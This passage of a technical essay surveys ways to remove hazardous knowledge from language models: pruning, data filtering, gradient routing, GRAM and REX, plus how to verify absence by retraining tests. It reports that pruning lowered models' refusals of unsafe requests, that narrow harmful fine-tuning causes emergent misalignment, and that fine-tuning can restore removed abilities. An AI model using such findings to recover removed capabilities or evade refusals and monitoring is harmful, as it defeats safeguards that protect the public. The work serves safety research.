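Programming is a borderline case. To write secure software, a model has to know how programs fail, and an attacker can use the same knowledge to break into them. An engineer could leave security out of the kept domain, but the model would then write less secure code.

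Dangerous abilities are even harder to exclude in biology, where an extremely narrow model can still have them. A model that works only with protein or DNA sequences can't write an email or plan a trip. But if it predicts how a change to a protein alters its function, those predictions could help someone design a toxin as well as a medicine.

Narrowing a model changes who can misuse it. A general assistant can explain a procedure to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and find mistakes. A sequence model returns sequences or numbers, and its user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the result. Carving out a biology model might therefore remove much of the help a beginner would need while leaving most of what an expert would want.

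The size of the kept domain matters too. "Biology" includes much that an enzyme designer never uses. A model restricted to the heat resistance of industrial enzymes would be easier to defend than one that handles all proteins. But keeping a narrower domain requires finer separation inside the network, and related skills, such as Python and other programming languages, seem the hardest to separate.

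### Combining narrow models

Narrow models can also be combined into a system with broad abilities. For example, a developer could write a program that passes work between a model that writes code, one that searches the scientific literature and one that plans experiments. The combined system might do things that none of the models can do alone, even if each model passes every test of narrowness.

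If *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* is right about the ensemble hypothesis, a general system is a collection of narrow problem-solvers with good procedures for choosing among them and combining their results. This is the best case for carving, because each piece can be both strong and truly narrow, but it also means someone could rebuild a general system from the pieces. If skill comes from one general method instead, combining carved models matters less, because each strong piece already contains the method.

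Choosing and combining models would still be hard. Errors build up when one model's output becomes the next one's input. If five models each do their part correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time. If the developer can check each step and retry it once if it fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chain about 95%. Combinations therefore work best where results are easy to check, such as in programming.

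A combination of narrow tools could have the wide range of skills that a system needs to act independently in the world. Unlike a single general model, though, it has connections between its parts where its owner can log or limit what passes through, or require a person to approve some of the steps. These protections depend on whoever runs the combination, so they don't constrain someone who has copies of all the models and wants to connect them without checks.

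A model carved to keep its Python skill is easier to combine with other systems. Software developers use Python to connect programs, so the model can write code that calls a chemistry tool or another language model. Removing knowledge from the model does little if it can freely call systems that still have that knowledge. Restricting the tools and networks it can reach may matter as much as the carving.

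### Abilities and dispositions

Safety also depends on a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. Two models may be equally able to write malicious code, while one refuses and the other complies. Developers train general models to refuse many harmful requests, and carving can undo some of that training because a score based on Python doesn't measure whether the model still refuses.

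Dhoka and colleagues found that all four of their models refused fewer unsafe requests after pruning. Refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% before pruning and from 29% to 51% afterwards. The researchers didn't judge whether the answers were harmful, and a damaged model may accept a request and then write nonsense, so the danger probably rose by less than these rates imply.

How often the carved model refused requests depended on the data used for recovery training. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. After recovery training that included safety examples, the carved model again refused more than half of the harmless requests. After training on a different mixture with no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

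Recovery training on Python files would resemble the second mixture, since ordinary code contains no refusals. If carving removed every other ability, the missing refusals would matter only for harmful requests about Python. If it left half of the model's medical or chemical knowledge in place, the carved model could be easier to misuse than the general model it came from. A developer can reduce this risk by adding refusals to the recovery data, but this means training on something outside the kept domain.

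Pruning can also protect. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful responses and set them to zero. For a weight $W$ and a loss $L$ measured on harmful responses, their score is

$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

This is almost the same estimate that Michaud and colleagues used for pruning, except that it keeps its sign. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful response less likely, so the weight supports that response. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the strongest support, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

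Deleting at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful responses in three models, even under strong jailbreaks. Scores on general tests, including programming and maths, largely held up. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the pruned models began refusing some harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about money.

Deleting weights that supported one type of harmful output also reduced other types. For example, deleting those that supported writing malware made the models less able to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm. These subjects have little knowledge in common, so the weights probably help produce harmful answers in general. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so much of the underlying knowledge evidently remained.

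When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they couldn't separate it from the models' other abilities. Some dispositions may therefore be easier to cut out than knowledge, and a few precise deletions may not be enough to remove knowledge of pathogens. The result also suggests that careless pruning could change a model's behaviour long before it removes what the model knows.

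The separation between harmful responses and useful abilities seems to come from training. Across checkpoints of the OLMo-3-7B model, the two became easier to separate as safety training progressed, especially once the developers trained the model to prefer good responses over bad ones. The separation was also clearer in larger models. How easily an engineer can prune a behaviour may therefore depend on how the developer trained the source model.

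### Limiting the spread of misbehaviour

Recovery training on one domain is a form of narrow fine-tuning, which can have surprisingly broad effects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave badly in response to ordinary, unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Normal Python files are very different from deliberately harmful advice, so there is no particular reason to expect this from an ordinary carved model. A training set with many intentionally unsafe programs would be more worrying.

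Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could contain the effect. They used fine-tuning data containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each kind of data, they used responses from a model already fine-tuned on it to find the weights that supported the behaviour but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They deleted these weights before fine-tuning and then checked how the model answered questions outside the harmful domain.

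The pruned models still learned the bad advice they were trained on, but they misbehaved less on other subjects. In most cases, deleting weights chosen with one kind of bad advice also reduced this wider misbehavior in models trained on another kind. Deleting random weights didn't have this effect, and neither did deleting the weights that support harmful responses to harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend on a small, separate set of weights that several narrow domains share.

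A developer could use this as a precaution before recovery training. The transfer between domains is encouraging because nobody can predict every kind of bad data. But the method doesn't remove the narrow misbehaviour, so a Python model trained on unsafe programs would still learn to write them. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". Their experiments also started from otherwise intact models, and a model that has lost half its experts or most of its neurons may not keep the same behaviours in the same weights.

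## Can training place abilities in parts that can later be removed?

Most of the methods described so far search a finished network for the places where training happened to put each ability. A developer who controls the training can instead choose those places in advance. EMO did something like this for groups of experts without using labels. In gradient routing, the developer labels text about a sensitive subject, such as virology, lets training on that text change only a small set of weights, and deletes those weights after training.

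The simpler alternative is data filtering, which leaves the marked text out of training. It is the natural baseline, because a model never trained on a subject has no knowledge of it to remove.

### Data filtering as the baseline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a long blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been discarded from the final stage of training.

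The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models' scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, stayed well below the unfiltered model's. By contrast, safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering also caused no visible loss of general ability. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, so there was limited knowledge for filtering to prevent.

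Deleting whole documents discards useful text if only a few sentences are about the sensitive subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

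The largest model trained with placeholders, which had 1.8 billion parameters, used about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Filtering out whole documents instead increased the computation needed by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered model was, which is reassuring because a model might have needed to know a subject to recognise questions about it.

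Filtering out actual weapons information had a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities.

Filtering has two practical problems. It produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company has to train two models if it wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory but not to everyone else. It also depends on accurate labels, because the model learns normally from any sensitive document the filter misses.

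### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting a model read the sensitive text while restricting which weights learn from it. In its simplest form, the rule for updating a weight $\theta_i$ after training example $x$ is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i-\eta\,m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask value $m_i(x)$ is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, every value is 1. The whole network is still used for the prediction because this mask, unlike a pruning mask, doesn't switch anything off.

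A toy model with two modules shows the effect. Suppose the general module has one weight $a$, the removable module has one weight $b$, and the model's skill at virology is $a+b$, where 1 is full skill. Both weights start at 0. If training on virology text is allowed to change both weights, it raises them equally until they add up to 1.

| Training on virology text | $a$ | $b$ | Skill after deleting $b$ |
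|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All text labelled and routed to $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled text raises $b$ to 0.8, then unlabelled text changes both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Labelled text filtered out, unlabelled text trains $a$ alone | 1 | – | 1 |

Ordinary training splits the skill between the modules, so deleting one leaves half of it. Routing puts all of it in $b$. In the last two rows, some of the virology text has no label. With filtering, this unlabelled text is enough to teach the general module $a$ the whole skill. With routing, $b$ has already learned most of the skill by the time the unlabelled text arrives, so $a$ has little error left to correct.

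Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second, and penalized large values. A new decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Filtering the training data would not have achieved this, because a network trained on only one group of digits could still reconstruct the other group well.

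### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the effect in the third row of the table absorption. They suggest it happens in three steps. First, routing some labelled text creates useful features in the removable part. Those features then help the model predict related unlabelled text. Finally, because these predictions are already fairly good, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

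This requires the removable part to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, has a separate expert for each domain and runs only one at a time, so the expert for general text learns from any sensitive text that lacks a label. In the researchers' tests, DEMix removed the subject only when every example had a label.

Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In one language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

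To test removal, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons, routed learning from the forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons, and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering labeled forest stories out of the training data, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model noticeably worse at the other stories.

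A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed twenty virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially damaged the whole model, raising its loss slightly more on ordinary web text than on virology. After brief training on web text and then on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. This lasting effect was modest, but it went beyond vocabulary, since the result was similar when the researchers excluded the twenty words from the loss calculation.

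Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game where it could walk to either a diamond or a ghost, and labelled which one it had reached in only some of the games. They routed the labelled games to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of squares, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. In principle, a developer could place an unwanted disposition in a removable part, as well as unwanted knowledge.

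### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed how the masks work, using a method called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked the error signal from passing back through some of the network's neurons, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. The new method calculates all the updates normally, then cancels the ones that would change the wrong weights. It sorts text into three groups.

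| Text | Removable part while predicting | Removable weights learn | General weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as sensitive | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled as general | Off | No | Yes |
| No label | On | Yes | Yes |

Switching off the removable part during training on some of the general text teaches the rest of the network to work without it. This should avoid the general damage that deletion caused in the virology experiment.

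Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. In each layer, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removable part was deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights, compared with 100% for filtering. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

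The researchers also looked at which weights training on Spanish text would change if no mask were applied. It would mostly change the removable weights, which supports Cloud and colleagues' explanation of absorption.

The more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so filtering the training data means either letting some biology in or losing other knowledge. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either a filter that discarded only biology articles or a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

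Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. This took 350 steps after selective gradient masking or strict filtering, 325 after milder filtering, and only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on chosen text. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds as much as the original training data contained. Some of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from it being slightly worse in general, since its retraining curve eventually resembled that of an equally weak model trained with the milder filter.

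### One model with sixteen configurations

Selective gradient masking produces two versions of a model, one with the removable part and one without. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends this to several subjects at once. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and described it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

GRAM adds extra neurons to the feed-forward network in every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the core network and $E_2$ to $E_5$ are four modules, the layer's output for input $h$ is

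$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}m_i\,E_i(h)$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. The label on the text determines which modules run during training, and the developer chooses which ones run afterwards, so there is no router.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core, and a random module is sometimes switched on. This trains the core to work with or without a module.

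The researchers report results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data and note the step at which it first reaches the restricted model's final loss on a subject. The ratio is that step number divided by the total number of steps. If the ordinary model needed 6,000 of its 10,000 steps, the restricted model has a ratio of 0.6 on that subject.

They first used children's stories with 48 topics, four of which were removable. The table gives average compute ratios. LoRA here means training a model on the general stories only, then freezing it and training a small add-on for each removable topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's predictions on unwanted text towards equal probabilities, much as Sasaki and colleagues did for text outside medicine.

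| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column, while retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt. The filtered models still had a ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English. Given the start of a story about a strange whirring sound, GRAM wrote about an alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots when the module was off.

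The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core network.

GRAM and LoRA again removed subjects about as well as filtering did, with little effect on general text. They also resisted retraining about as well as filtering when the researchers trained the models on half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the text up to 200 times. This retraining largely undid MaxEnt's removal. GRAM needed one training run to cover the five combinations tested, while filtering needed five. The researchers caution that an attacker with much more data or computation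 would probably recover part of a removed ability, even from a filtered model.

Four modules that can each be on or off give sixteen configurations. The main tests covered the five with at most one module on. In a further test with all four on, GRAM did as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse when several add-ons were active at once.

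GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering and LoRA. In a 400-million-parameter model with labels on only half of the data, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the others. This is probably GRAM's most useful advantage, because no company can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the labels here were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised documents, which may be harder to absorb.

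### Larger models and untested steps

The researchers trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after retraining.

However, the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. The largest model used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so it could have a much lower ratio and still be better at virology.

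Resistance to retraining also grew with model size partly because of how the researchers tested it. They always retrained on half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the smallest model's original data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker trying to restore an ability in a larger model would presumably use more data.

All the results are losses on text, so they don't show whether a model could help with a real task in virology. The researchers also haven't tested what happens when a GRAM model is trained to follow instructions, a step every commercial assistant needs. That training could mix the subjects together again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models uses GRAM and that the company isn't sure any ever will.

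### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

Gradient routing, selective gradient masking and GRAM all require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to get a similar separation in mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. Their method, called REX, starts by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert $i$, it compares how often the router picks it on the two kinds of text:

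$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{hazardous}}-f_i^{\text{general}}$$

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals. It then continues training, letting hazardous text change only the copies and general text change only the original experts. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. After training, the developer deletes the copies.

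As a control, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random from one of the models, Intern-S2. Its score on WMDP-Bio barely changed, from 79.4% to 78.9%, while deleting the copies lowered it to 64.3%. So the copies held some of the hazardous knowledge, but most of it was elsewhere. The attention heads and any shared experts stay frozen during relocation, so any knowledge of the subject stored in them remains. Jin and colleagues therefore added a clean-up step that uses RMU on the remaining experts.

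They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores in percent.

| Model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned with the copies put back, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
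| The same, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Clean-up alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

In REX's main result, Qwen's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after fine-tuning, while the score with the best competing unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But REX put the copies back before fine-tuning, so that they could absorb whatever the model relearned, and then deleted them again. A developer can do that before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model can't, because the copies are missing. In the closest test of that situation, fine-tuning without the copies, the models regained between about half and two thirds of the points they had lost. The fine-tuning data was chosen to exclude the life sciences, so this test was much milder than a deliberate attack.

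Results for cybersecurity were better. Qwen's score on the corresponding test fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and rose only to 35.9% after fine-tuning without the copies. Removing biology slightly reduced Qwen's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, the broad academic test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and over half of the loss was in biology and health subjects.

Separation can therefore begin after pretraining and still do better than unlearning alone, much as EMO's shared pools still helped when introduced late. Separating late seems less durable than keeping the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up against training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, although they were smaller and had less to relearn.

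### Subjects nobody named

All of these methods start with a list of subjects to remove, while carving starts with a list of what to keep. If a GRAM model has modules for virology and nuclear physics, removing them leaves every dangerous ability that wasn't assigned to a module.

A longer list of removable topics helps to some extent. When the researchers raised the number of removable topics in the children's stories from 4 to 20, GRAM could still separate them, though removal became slightly weaker. But keeping only Python would mean removing far more than twenty story topics.

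A developer could try to use GRAM in reverse, treating Python as the core and everything else as removable. The labels would be easy to produce, and the developer wouldn't need a list of dangers. But since GRAM approximates data filtering, the core would presumably resemble a model trained on Python alone, without the benefits of starting from a general model. To get those benefits, the core would have to learn from the other text too.

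GRAM has a setting for this that controls how often sensitive text may change the core. The researchers tested its whole range on the children's stories. When sensitive text never changed the core, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always did, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89, and retraining raised the second to 0.97. Learning from the sensitive text improved the core, but the core also kept more of what deletion was supposed to remove. A Python core would probably face a similar trade-off on a much larger scale, because the removable subjects made up only 1% of the data in the experiment on real text.

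Overlap is a problem even for subjects on the list. In the toy model, suppose ordinary biology text has already raised the general weight $a$ to 0.6. Training on virology text then adds only the remaining 0.4, and deleting $b$ leaves the 0.6 in place. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could still do better than filtering, because a filter broad enough to prevent the dangerous skill might make a model useless at biology, whereas routing might isolate a narrower part of the subject. Anthropic describes this kind of entanglement as a deeper open problem that might make any method fail.

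### Re-deriving missing knowledge

A model with strong general reasoning and enough related science could in principle work out the missing knowledge, since people originally discovered everything in a virology textbook. A user might also supply the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information provided this way, and no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

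A reader raised this objection in response to an online post about GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues. The reply was that removal is still useful. If a model has to read a lot of virology before it can help with a weapon, the company running it can notice what the user is supplying and step in. An attacker also needs more resources if the model has to derive the knowledge each time instead of recalling it.

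The monitoring argument is persuasive for a model that stays on a company's servers, but it doesn't apply once someone has the weights. The cost argument applies in both cases, though the protection it gives depends on how much help the model needs.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how far the rest of a model's training can make up for missing data. They withheld the training signal for individual skills in models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as text, simple bracket languages and web text. A chess model that had never explicitly trained on responding to check ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had, apparently because it had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the game.

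When Marosi and Antal then trained the models on the withheld data, the models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model needed. This fraction fell as the models improved. The models learned a control rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, which suggests that they already had most of the withheld skill and didn't just learn quickly in general. A model with 7 billion parameters regained a withheld programming language in the same way, which suggests that a Python model may not stay limited to Python.

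This can be consistent with the finding that filtering and GRAM become more effective as models grow. Those studies compared a restricted model with an unrestricted one of the same size, while Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needed to catch up. A larger model can fall further behind its unrestricted counterpart and still need less data to learn the missing skill. The amount of data seems more important for misuse, because an attacker cares about what the model can be made to do, not how it compares with an unreleased one.

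Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability instead of preventing it. They were able to predict the delay in larger models from smaller ones, so before training the full model, a developer might at least be able to estimate how long a removal will last.

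## How could anyone verify that an ability is absent?

Marosi and Antal knew exactly which data they had withheld, so they knew which abilities to test. An engineer who carves a Python model out of a general one has no list of abilities to test, because the original model learned from text about almost everything. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the ability, may have it but rarely use it successfully, or may have failed because of the question's format. The easiest evidence to collect is the weakest, but several kinds can narrow down the explanation.

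### What a clean benchmark result shows

A benchmark covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include. Testing randomly chosen subjects helps with this. Suppose an evaluator compiles a catalogue of 10,000 subjects from university course lists and tests a carved model on 300 of them, chosen at random. If the model fails all 300, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail at least 99% of the catalogue. That still leaves up to 100 subjects that the model might pass, which could include virology.

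Rare successes are another problem. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 2,048 failures, the limit is about 0.15%. That sounds low, but an attacker can make many attempts too.

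| True success rate | Chance that 2,048 attempts all fail | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 81% | 10% | 63% |

A model with a success rate of 0.1% could easily pass this test and still produce a working result for someone who tries 1,000 times. Song and Zheng made 2,048 attempts on each maths problem and still warn that successes they didn't observe "may be rare rather than impossible".

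Testing more tasks increases the number of attempts needed for each one. If an evaluator tests 100 tasks and wants to be 95% confident that all 100 limits hold, a simple correction is to require 99.95% confidence for each task. Keeping the limit at 0.15% then takes about 5,200 attempts per task.

The formula also needs the right kind of count for $n$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the zero and near-zero results that AI developers report. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither number can simply be used as $n$. Even 2,048 independent attempts at one task support a limit only for that task, with that prompt and those settings.

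For tasks with several steps, the limit depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent has to complete four steps in order and succeeds at each one 10% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 40 attempts is about 0.3%. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 58%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that ten failures and no successes at each of four steps can support a 1% limit on the chance of finishing the whole task within 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but within only 10 attempts if they erase none. A coding agent that saves its files is closer to the second case.

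Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result on a benchmark of this size is therefore quite good evidence about common failures but almost useless for rare ones.

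More skilful testing can help more than additional prompts. For example, a procedure might appear to find the ability in 90% of models that have it and 10% of models that don't. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds that the ability is absent by nine, because that result is nine times as likely without the ability (0.9 against 0.1). Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about the two lower rates. But if the procedure appeared to find the ability equally often in both kinds of model, finding nothing would provide no evidence either way.

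### Retraining against a control

Retraining is a powerful way to bring out a hidden ability, but almost any model can learn chemistry if it trains for long enough. The test therefore needs a control, which is a model of the same size that never learned the subject. I.e. the useful quantity is a relearning ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{training tokens the carved model needs to reach a target score}}{\text{training tokens the control needs to reach it}}$$

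A ratio near 1 means the carved model has no head start over a model learning the subject for the first time, while a ratio near 0 means it needs very little training by comparison.

Suppose the target is 50% on a chemistry exam. The control needs 40 million tokens of chemistry to reach it and the carved model needs 2 million, so $R$ is 0.05. Some of this twentyfold head start may come from general skills, such as reading English well. To check, the evaluator can train both models on something neither has seen, such as the rules of an invented board game. If the carved model needs half as many tokens as the control to learn the game, general skills might explain a factor of two. The remaining factor of ten would probably come from leftover chemistry knowledge. Marosi and Antal's control rule served a similar purpose.

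The compute measures in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* and Rathi and Radford's work show how much of an ability is missing, and $R$ shows how quickly it comes back.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* could include a proper control because its models were so small. For a large carved model, the control could take as much compute as training a new model of that size. The paper compared models by their fastest recovery at any learning rate, which is sensible because an attacker would also look for the best settings.

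Most methods for removing knowledge from finished models do badly on retraining tests. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method it tested on knowledge from pretraining. Later methods have not solved the problem. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a range of removal methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then retrained the resulting versions. Most versions regained the removed biology knowledge within tens of training steps in at least some settings.

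Such results could partly reflect new learning, so it matters whether the retraining data covered the test questions. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) removed a set of facts from a model until its accuracy on them was 0%, retrained it on a small portion of them, and tested it on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. The model could hardly have learned those facts from the retraining data, so they must have survived the removal.

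Training on unrelated material can also restore an ability. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in networks small enough for researchers to interpret directly. Erased concepts returned after training on other concepts, and the weights mostly moved back along the path they had taken during erasure.

A carved model can't regain a deleted expert by undoing a small change like this, but it might rebuild the ability from the parts that remain. None of the pruning studies described earlier retrained a carved model on its removed domains and compared it with a control.

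The ratio can mislead in both directions. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one kind of image with controls that had never seen it. The unlearned models all recovered more than the control on photographs of faces, but less on handwritten digits. A ratio above 1 might mean that the removal damaged the model's ability to learn anything. The invented board game would help to reveal such damage.

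A more basic objection is that two networks can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed how quickly models learned without changing what they did. In short training runs, this could make O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model relearn about as fast as an unfiltered one, or make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. The speed of relearning therefore doesn't prove whether the knowledge was still there. Trying many training settings makes the test more convincing, but it can't cover every version of the same network.

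### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to search the model's internal activity for traces of the removed subject, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from that activity. If a probe can predict from a carved model's neurons whether a molecule is toxic, some knowledge of chemistry has survived, but a probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

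Suppose two neurons record whether a molecule is toxic in the following way.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | -1 | No |
| -1 | 1 | No |
| -1 | -1 | Yes |

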